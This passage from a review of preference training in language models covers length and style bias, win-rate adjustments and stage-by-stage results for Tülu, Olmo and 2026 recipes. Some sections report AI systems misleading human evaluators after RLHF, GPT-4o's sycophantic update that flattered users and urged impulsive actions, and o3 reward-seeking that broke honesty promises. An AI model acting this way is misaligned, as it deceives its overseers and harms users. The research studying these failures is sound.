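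Such labels may still depend indirectly on human judgment. The small Llama and Qwen models that wrote the weak pairs had already had preference training, so the difference between their answers may partly reflect earlier human choices. A rule based on model size also works only where larger models are better in the way the developer wants. If larger models were more persuasive but no more honest, the same rule would train models to be more persuasive, and someone would have to notice the problem.

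## Gains that come from length, style and persuasion

A comparison records which answer the judge chose, but not why. If judges often choose longer answers, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher, even if the judges chose them for their detail. The policy can then raise its score by writing more without adding detail.

Training can make a model almost always write in a style that judges only slightly prefer, while raising its win rate very little. Suppose that the reference model writes short and long answers equally often, that both kinds are equally good, and that judges choose the long one 56% of the time. The reward model then scores long answers 0.24 points higher. At a beta of 0.1 the optimal policy gives the long answer 92% of the time, and at 0.04 over 99% of the time. Yet judges with the same taste would prefer either policy to the reference model only about 53%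 of the time.

### How much of the reward comes from length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect on 7B Llama models trained with PPO. It used three sets of comparisons: human judgments of answers to open-ended questions (WebGPT), StackExchange answers ranked by upvotes (Stack), and conversations with two replies written by a language model, one meant to be better than the other (RLCD).

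| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer was preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and learned reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

On WebGPT, the labels favored longer answers only slightly, but the reward model's scores correlated strongly with length. Singhal and colleagues traced this to how the reward models learned. On most pairs, the models' predictions stayed close to 50/50, and their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favored the longer answer. Length was apparently the easiest pattern to learn from noisy data.

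To get the last row of the table, the researchers sorted answers by length into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after PPO within each bin. The 2% for WebGPT is uncertain because PPO lengthened the answers so much that few bins contained answers from both before and after training. When the researchers tripled the KL penalty, which held the average length to 120 tokens, the share was 15%. The paper's introduction says that PPO's improvements disappear at similar lengths in two of the three settings. This overstates the result for RLCD, where about a quarter of the gain remains. The figure for Stack may be high partly because the starting model's answers were already close to the maximum length.

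Preference training doesn't always reward length. A reward model trained on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons gave slightly lower scores to longer answers, and PPO against it did not make the model's answers longer. This may be because refusals are often both short and harmless.

### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward with a formula that ignored everything except length:

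reward = 1 − | length / target − 1 |

The targets were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The table shows win rates against the SFT model, with average lengths in parentheses. The judges were AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators, which are prompted OpenAI models.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
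| PPO with the length reward and no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers from the SFT model | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

A formula that used no preference labels did about as well as reward models trained on up to 100,000 comparisons. So the win rate in these experiments is no evidence that the policy learned anything from the labels except to write longer responses.

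But a bias toward length among the simulated judges doesn't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the policy trained for length won 56% of the time with answers that averaged 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight answers gave longer ones, at 141 tokens, but won only 48% of the time. Training for length must have changed something else. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy lengthened its answers with more description instead. On RLCD, removing the penalty produced much longer answers and cut the win rate from 64% to 51%. On Stack, removing it made almost no difference.

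### Win rates adjusted for length and style

AlpacaEval 2 corrects for the judge's bias toward longer answers by estimating win rates at equal length, as Stiennon and colleagues did with their summaries in 2020. The benchmark's method comes from *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024). According to *RainbowPO* (2024), a logistic regression predicts the judge's choice from the model, the instruction and the difference in length, and the adjusted win rate is the average prediction with the effect of length removed.

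Suppose the regression predicts that the judge will prefer a model's answer 60% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 0.41 on the Bradley-Terry scale. If 0.30 of that lead comes from the answer's extra length, the adjusted lead is 0.11 and the adjusted win rate is 53%.

This adjustment raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.93 to 0.98. Arena's human votes were not adjusted for length, so the improvement suggests that the AI judge favored longer answers more than people did.

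People's votes also depend on style. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how Chatbot Arena, which LMSYS then ran, added style to the formula behind its scores:

P(A beats B) = σ( strength of A − strength of B + effect of style differences )

The formula includes length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. For each feature, LMSYS divides the difference between the two answers by their total, so 20 extra tokens count for far more when the answers are 20 and 40 tokens long than when they are 500 and 520. It then estimates the models' strengths and the effects of style together from the same votes.

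Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If each feature is scaled to a standard deviation of 1, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally strong opponent's wins 56% of the time, an advantage of about 43 Elo points. When the regression left out length, the coefficient for lists was higher, at 0.111, because answers with lists also tend to be long.

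The adjustment can change the order of models considerably. In a June 2025 copy of the leaderboard, Cherry AI's *Model Leaderboard* (2025), four of the models that shared third place were within 6 points of one another. With style control, they ranked from second, for a model from OpenAI, to seventh, for one from xAI. The site, now called Arena, still publishes its text rankings with and without style control. On November 22, the top ten text models in Arena (2026) were within 26 points of one another, so an effect as large as the one measured in 2024 could easily reorder them.

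These adjustments cover only the features that someone thought to include. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records two more biases in votes cast during ordinary chats. Visitors favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had just been using. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that also adjusts for loading time. None of these adjustments corrects for answers that are wrong but convincing.

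### Approval without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes wrong answers more convincing. They chose two tasks with known correct answers:

- In a reading task, the model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which option was right.
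- In a programming task, the model wrote a solution to a problem from APPS. Ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and could run tests of their own.

The evaluators earned more for correct decisions and weren't told whether an answer came from the model before or after training. The researchers trained 7B models with PPO, using two different reward models for the reading task. One was trained on judgments that people made about similar arguments with no time limit, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, there weren't enough human judgments to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

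| | Reading, unhurried judgments | Reading, Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases, so most of the increase in approval did not reflect better quality. In the first case, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time. Harder questions don't explain the last row, because it covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The evaluators also kept trying, spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, instead of 540).

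Giving labelers more time evidently didn't prevent the problem. Approval of wrong answers rose by 24.1 points with the reward model trained on the unhurried labels and by 23.5 points with the one trained on quick votes. The two sets of labels also differ in size and subject, so this isn't a clean test of label quality.

The trained model misled people in several ways. In the reading task, it invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for the wrong option, whereas the starting model sometimes switched sides halfway through. In one programming example, the trained model's solution passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The starting model's solution passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test. The trained model's code was also harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on the few tests they wrote.

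Wen and colleagues also trained the models with the same method but rewarded only correct answers, a control that most studies of preference training lack. Correctness improved and approval of wrong answers rose much less, which points to the imperfect rewards rather than PPO as the cause. Yet overall approval rose only slightly or even fell, so human approval can be misleading even when correctness improves. In the reading task, this training didn't improve the models' arguments, and unconvincing arguments left evaluators unsure about correct answers.

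The models were small, the time limits were short, and the programming reward was much cruder than the test suites a developer could use. The Arena result is the most relevant to ordinary preference training, because its reward model was trained on a widely used set of human votes.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A commercial release showed a similar gap between approval and quality. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI began rolling back the update three days later.

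OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes part of a model update's sycophancy to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes rate agreeable answers more highly. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

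A modest change in weights can have this effect. As a hypothetical example, suppose the primary signal subtracts 1 point for flattery and users' ratings add 3. If the ratings make up 20% of the total reward, flattery still lowers the total by 0.2 points. At 30%, flattery raises it by 0.2 points, so training begins to encourage it.

OpenAI's tests missed the problem. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users in a live trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt "slightly off", but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. Such trials count thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences, so the test shared a bias with the training signal, a danger that Ziegler and colleagues had warned of in 2019.

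OpenAI's account doesn't report a training run without the new signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery the signal caused. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

A model may also learn to aim at whatever it expects its grader to reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's o3 on invented documents about their grader. A version from late in training broke a promise of honesty 87% of the time after fine-tuning on documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time after fine-tuning on documents in which it rewarded honesty. The figures for an earlier version were 40% and 24%. The study concerns reinforcement learning in general,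 in a run aimed at capabilities with no safety training, so it doesn't show that preference training has the same effect.

### Gains that survive the adjustments

As with the 2020 summaries, adjusting for length may remove part of a real improvement. A list may make instructions easier to follow, and an explanation is often useful in answering a question about reasoning. LMSYS acknowledges that its adjustment can't separate these benefits from bias, because it only observes votes and doesn't assign lengths at random.

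Style also leaves much of people's voting unexplained. *chatbot arena analysis*, by ascl1u, used 98,000 Arena votes to try to predict the winner from 11 features of length, formatting and tone, without the meaning of the text. The prediction scored 0.656 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Some of the unexplained voting is random variation between voters, but much of it could reflect the substance of the answers.

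In one of Singhal and colleagues' experiments, preference training produced answers that were both better and shorter. They removed pairs from the Stack data until longer answers had no advantage. The new reward model was less accurate, at 62% instead of 70%. But the policy trained against it beat the ordinary PPO policy 57% of the time, and its answers averaged 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the SFT model. The upvotes in the Stack data therefore contained useful information that the original reward model had missed because it relied on length. The same remedy failed on WebGPT, where the balanced reward model was right only 53% of the time, little better than guessing.

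Several of the gains in earlier sections remain after accounting for length. In one 2020 comparison, length explained only about a third of the gap between a preference-trained model and its SFT counterpart. In Hugging Face's reproduction, the PPO models won at every summary length. The large improvements that Lanchantin and colleagues measured on AlpacaEval 2 were already adjusted for length.

In the Tülu experiments, preference training also improved accuracy on grade-school math problems, where a wrong answer gets no credit however well the model presents it. Length may still have contributed, because a model that writes out more of its working can reach the right answer more often.

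## What preference training adds in released models from Llama 2 to 2026

Developers now put a language model through several kinds of training after SFT, so the contribution of preference training can't be determined from the finished model's scores alone. A few developers publish scores after each stage, which allows a rough estimate. In the two best-documented open projects, preference training accounts for between 30% and all of the average improvement after SFT. Language models and fixed rules supplied the labels in both projects.

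### Llama 2 and its million human comparisons

For Llama 2, a family of open models from 2023, Meta reported collecting more than 1.4 million human comparisons, almost nine times as many as Anthropic had in 2022. It stopped collecting demonstrations after about 27,500 and moved the effort to comparisons, because the SFT model's answers were often as good as those the labelers wrote.

Meta collected the comparisons in weekly batches and trained five versions of the chat model so that labelers were always judging answers from a recent one. The reward models became more accurate with more data and were still improving when collection ended. The final helpfulness reward model matched labelers' choices only about 63% of the time overall, and 81% of the time when labelers had rated one answer significantly better.

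Each new version used more labels and a better reward model, and started from a newer policy. The last version also added PPO, whereas earlier ones were trained only to imitate the best of several sampled answers. The improvement between versions therefore doesn't show how much came from repeated rounds and how much from more data.

Open projects with smaller budgets turned to preference labels from AI models and to DPO. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023) reported that DPO greatly improved open-ended answers in models of up to 70 billion parameters and made the answers longer. It found little sign that DPO changed the models' underlying capabilities, though scores on a multilingual test dropped.

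### Scores after each stage

The Allen Institute for AI releases its models after every stage of training. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 models with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on about 30,000 prompts whose answers a program could check. The reward was 10 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a KL penalty. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) applied the recipe to the institute's own pretrained models. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) used the same three stages to train Think models, which write out their reasoning before answering, and Instruct models, which answer directly.

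The table shows average benchmark scores. The Tülu averages are the published ones and cover 12 benchmarks, or 10 for the largest model. The Olmo averages give equal weight to the 17 benchmarks that appear in both the Think and Instruct published results. The two families' averages aren't comparable.

| | After SFT | After preference training | After reinforcement learning | Preference training's share of the gain |
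|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 | 91% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 | 100% |
| Tülu 3 405B | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 | 66% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 41.3 | 48.7 | 52.8 | 64% |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 50.3 | 60.6 | 66.2 | 65% |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 62.2 | 64.3 | 67.1 | 44% |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 69.7 | 71.7 | 73.4 | 53% |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | 69.7 | 71.7 | 76.3 | 30% |

The last two rows describe the same model at two points in its final stage, reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues first released it after 750 steps, then continued the run to 2,300. Preference training's share fell from 53% to 30%, although the preference training itself was the same. The share would probably have fallen further with more steps, because the model was still improving when the researchers ran out of computing resources.

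The longer run also undid one of the gains from preference training. On AlpacaEval 2, which measures the quality of open-ended answers, the 32B Think model scored 69.1 after SFT and 78.6 after DPO. Reinforcement learning lowered the score to 74.2 in the first release and 69.1 in the second, the same as after SFT. Over the same period, the score on IFBench, which tests how well a model follows unfamiliar instructions such as unusual formatting rules, rose from 34.4 to 68.1.

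### What the averages depend on

AlpacaEval 2 accounts for 43% of DPO's total gain for the 8B Tülu model and 90% for the 405B model. Without that benchmark, DPO adds only 0.2 points to the 405B average, while reinforcement learning adds 1.0, most of it on the math benchmark MATH. The ranking of the two stages therefore depends on whether a reader cares mainly about conversation or about problems with definite answers. Part of DPO's gain on AlpacaEval 2 may also come from similar preferences in the labeler and the judge, since GPT-4o labeled DPO's training comparisons and a model from the same family judges the benchmark.

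Some of the math gains also depended on the choice of test. Lambert and colleagues set aside several benchmarks that they didn't look at while developing the models. DPO raised the 8B model's score on MATH from 31.5 to 42.0, but its score on DeepMind Mathematics, one of the unseen benchmarks, rose only from 32.3 to 33.0. The 70B model's score rose by 8.6 points on MATH and fell slightly on DeepMind Mathematics. The researchers suspect that the models had learned to write answers in LaTeX, a typesetting language that MATH often requires, and that on the unseen test this interfered with the models' working and with the program that extracted their answers.

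The overall improvement carried over to five unseen tests, each covering a different skill. The 8B model's average rose from 29.9 to 31.9 with DPO, then to 32.4 with reinforcement learning. The 70B model's average rose from 41.0 to 44.4 with DPO and did not change with reinforcement learning.

Random variation between training runs also makes small differences hard to interpret. Three 70B SFT runs that differed only in random seed scored 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6. That 2.6-point spread is nearly three-quarters of the 3.6 points DPO later added. The researchers kept the best SFT run, so luck may have raised the starting score and made DPO's contribution look smaller than it was.

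Preference training can also do harm that average scores don't show. DPO lowered the 8B Tülu model's safety score from 93.1 to 87.2. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO and remained high after reinforcement learning. Training only on pairs judged by GPT-4.1 produced less sycophantic agreement than training only on pairs in which the preferred answer came from a large model and the rejected one from a small model.

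### Separating one stage from the next

Each stage starts from the model the previous one produced. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) points out that a single sequence of stages therefore can't distinguish what a stage adds from what it inherits, so it compares five sequences of SFT, DPO and GRPO. Ettinger and colleagues ran a smaller test of this kind on Olmo 3 Think 7B, with ten benchmarks and 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

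| Starting point | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 70.1 | 71.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 | 74.1 |

Preference training added 2.6 points without reinforcement learning and 2.2 with it. Reinforcement learning added 1.8 points after SFT alone and 1.4 after DPO. The gains from the two stages therefore overlap a little, but each stage keeps most of its gain when the other is also used. Each combination was run only once, so the overlap could be due to chance. On these averages, reinforcement learning reached a higher score after DPO than after SFT alone but gained slightly less, although Ettinger and colleagues write that it brings greater improvements after DPO.

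The stages also improved different skills. DPO alone raised the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, by 7.3 points but lowered it on IFEval, an instruction-following test, by 2.0. Reinforcement learning alone raised the LiveCodeBench score by 2.9 points and the IFEval score by 4.9.

A training stage can help the next one in ways its own scores don't show. For the Instruct models, Ettinger and colleagues removed chat pairs in which the chosen and rejected answers differed in length by more than 100 tokens. This made the DPO model's answers shorter and lowered its math scores. But after reinforcement learning, the model did better than one that had started that stage with longer answers and higher scores. The researchers think being concise helped the 7B model make better use of the 8,000 tokens it could write per answer during reinforcement learning.

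DPO also raised the chance that at least one of 32 attempts at a competition problem was correct. This gives reinforcement learning more correct answers to reinforce, since it can't reward an answer the model never produces. Lambert and colleagues found that a Tülu model could reach the same training reward on math problems from either the SFT or the DPO version, but it moved further from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, when it began from the SFT version. The stronger starting point usually led to better test scores.

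One experiment shows that preference training can improve a model even when imitating the preferred answers makes it worse. For Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues used a strong model, Qwen3 32B, to write the chosen answers and a tiny model to write the rejected ones. Further SFT on the chosen answers alone lowered a 7B development model's average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs instead raised it to 72.9. As with the weak pairs tested on Tülu 3, the useful information was in the contrast between the answers.

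### Prompts, answers and the amount of data

In the preference stage, Lambert and colleagues found that more comparisons helped when they came with more prompts. Expanding a set of 64,000 comparisons to 383,000 by pairing more answers to the same prompts left the average benchmark score about the same and slightly lowered three of the individual scores. Prompts that the model hadn't seen during SFT worked slightly better than reused ones, and a mixture worked best. These results give cleaner evidence for prompt variety than comparing whole datasets does.

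They also found that DPO worked better when the pairs included answers from the SFT model, which shows that comparisons should involve answers the model might give. They call these answers on-policy data, but the SFT model wrote them once, before DPO began, so the result doesn't measure the effect of generating new answers as the policy changes.

As Ettinger and colleagues added preference pairs, scores on AlpacaEval 2 and a set of logic puzzles peaked at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while scores on AIME 2024 kept improving beyond that point. They therefore tuned the size of the dataset. Adding more programming prompts lowered the programming scores, so the subject of a prompt is a poor guide to what the model will learn from it.

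The choice of AI judge mattered little. When Lambert and colleagues had five language models label the same 10,000 sets of answers, the resulting policies averaged between 56.6 and 57.3. The answers being compared mattered more, as tests on a 7B Olmo model that averaged 51.9 after SFT show:

| Comparisons used for DPO | Average |
|---|---|
| The previous generation's data | 55.5 |
| Newer judge and newer models writing the answers | 55.4 |
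| The same, but always including weak models and rejecting the worst answer | 57.4 |
| A large model's answers over a small model's, with no judge | 57.6 |
| Judged pairs and large-over-small pairs together | 60.4 |

Using better models to write the answers and a better judge to compare them brought no improvement at first, probably because all the answers were good and those in each pair differed too little. Making the rejected answers worse added 2 points. Combining the two kinds of pairs added nearly 3 more, but over two-thirds of that gain came from one reasoning benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard.

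Training settings could outweigh all these choices. Lambert and colleagues tried 11 combinations of algorithm and settings on one dataset, starting from an SFT model that averaged 55.7. Only two beat that score. The best used a version of DPO that adjusts for answer length, and reached 57.3 after one pass through the data. The same settings gave 53.4 after three passes, and a lower beta gave 46.8. As in the experiments on over-optimization, the model fell below its starting score when training moved it too far.

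PPO performed almost as well as DPO in a later comparison, but it took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took about 4 hours on one. The researchers had made little effort to tune PPO, so the comparison helps explain why open developers choose DPO more than it shows which algorithm is better.

### The recipes of 2026

Newer recipes disagree about where preference training belongs and what it is for. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a Swiss family of open models, puts it after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning added 5.6 points on IFEval for the 8B model and 7.3 for the 70B model. DPO then brought large gains in conversation and tool use:

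| Gain from DPO | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 12.1 | 33.5 |
| Arena-Hard | 13.9 | 38.8 |
| Tool use | 13.1 | 12.5 |

Longer answers may explain part of the 70B model's improvement in conversation. Reinforcement learning had cut its average chat answer from 367 tokens to 253, and DPO raised it to 495. DPO may therefore have contributed partly by reversing a side effect of reinforcement learning. Tülu applies DPO before reinforcement learning, so DPO's score there would not include such a reversal. A final stage trains the Apertus models to follow a written charter.

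*Rufus-Air* (2026) uses eight training stages. SFT is followed by six stages of reinforcement learning or agent training, which cover reasoning, programming, instructions, search and other tool use. RLHF comes last and targets open-ended quality, for which no strict check exists. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes an Arabic-centered model, uses preference training for a much narrower purpose. After SFT, the model was prone to repeating itself endlessly, and a short round of preference training cut the average rate of these loops from 13.8% to 1.2%. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers followed.

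*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, says that developers often skip preference training for reasoning and agent work with checkable results. It argues that preference training shapes taste well but correctness poorly. But preference training improved the math and programming of Olmo 3's Think models before any reinforcement learning. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, takes a middle view, that preference training adjusts the ranking among behaviors that SFT has already made available.

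In these recipes, checkable rewards now produce much of the improvement in math, programming and following precise instructions, while comparisons matter most for the quality of open-ended answers, though the division isn't strict. The share of the gain that still comes from preference labels varies too much between models to give as one figure. *Jais 3* uses preference labels to fix a single fault, while *Apertus 1.5* relies on them for most of its progress in conversation.

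### Where the labels come from

People did not choose the preferred answers in the comparisons used to train Tülu 3 or Olmo 3. GPT-4o labeled most of the Tülu pairs by rating each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. For about 20,000 of the 8B model's 271,000 pairs, GPT-4o instead relaxed one of the prompt's requirements, and an answer to the altered prompt served as the losing answer. In all 200,000 of Olmo 3 Think's pairs, the larger model's answer wins by rule. The same rule decides about half of the Instruct pairs, and GPT-4.1 judged most of the rest.

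People still contributed many of the prompts, including requests taken from real conversations with chatbots.

The last stage, reinforcement learning, also uses AI judgment. General chat made up about a fifth of the prompts for Olmo 3 Think and 29% of those for Instruct. A language model scored each answer to these prompts from 0 to 1, sometimes comparing it with a reference answer. Checkable rewards therefore don't account for all of the gain in the table's last stage. When the researchers trained on checkable instructions alone, the model followed instructions better but its AlpacaEval score fell. Mixing in judged chat prompts prevented the drop.

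Lambert and colleagues also tried adding a reward model's scores to the checkable rewards for math problems. This made the results noisier and the math scores worse, so adding a learned reward doesn't help where a program can already check the answers.

### Stronger models before preference training begins

Much of the progress between generations comes before preference training. On the 17 benchmarks used above, the finished OLMo 2 32B averages 41.8, while Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B averages 50.3 after SFT alone and 66.2 when finished. At least 8.5 of the 24.4 points between the finished models therefore came from pretraining and SFT. The true figure is probably higher, because OLMo 2's score includes the gains from its own preference training and reinforcement learning. Similarly, in the 2024 study of four components, Llama 3 8B after SFT slightly outscored the larger Llama 2 13B after DPO.

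Interconnects' *RLHF roundup* argues that preference training extracts performance from a pretrained model, so developers need to start with a strong one. This fits the studies from 2022, in which trained models seemed to draw largely on abilities they had before preference training.

A "stronger pretrained model" in 2025 has also already had some of what developers in 2022 would have called fine-tuning. Before SFT, Olmo 3 goes through "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens, which include instructions and worked reasoning as well as math and code. Midtraining raised the 7B model's average on math tests from 23.5 to 59.8. Olmo 3's SFT data then added answers from several stronger models. The Instruct models started from the Think version's SFT model, which added another 3.3 points in a test at 7B.

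Better preference data explains a smaller but well-tested part of the progress. With the starting model held fixed, replacing the previous generation's preference data raised the 7B Olmo model's average score by 4.9 points. Repeated rounds of comparison are harder to assess. They were central to Llama 2, but Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 improved considerably with one round of DPO each. However, both models learn from their own latest answers in the final stage of training, which may give them some of the same benefit.

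We can't tell from stage scores how much each factor matters, because the order of the stages, the data and the tests all changed between generations. Math makes up 4 of the 17 Olmo benchmarks and open-ended chat only one, which favors reinforcement learning. A fair test would train both old and new pretrained models on both old and new preference comparisons, then evaluate every combination on the same benchmarks. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5 among models with public checkpoints after every stage, so outside researchers could run parts of this test.

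Published results don't show how much preference training adds to the strongest models. In November 2024, Lambert and colleagues noted that none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena had released its post-training data. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still don't publish scores for their leading models after each stage of training, or say how many preference comparisons they collect and how many of those come from people.

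The open recipes may be a poor guide to what these companies do. Tülu 3 took its labels from GPT-4o, and Olmo 3 took its chosen answers from Qwen3 32B, which was stronger than the models being trained. A company with the best model has no stronger one to use this way, so it may still depend more on human comparisons.
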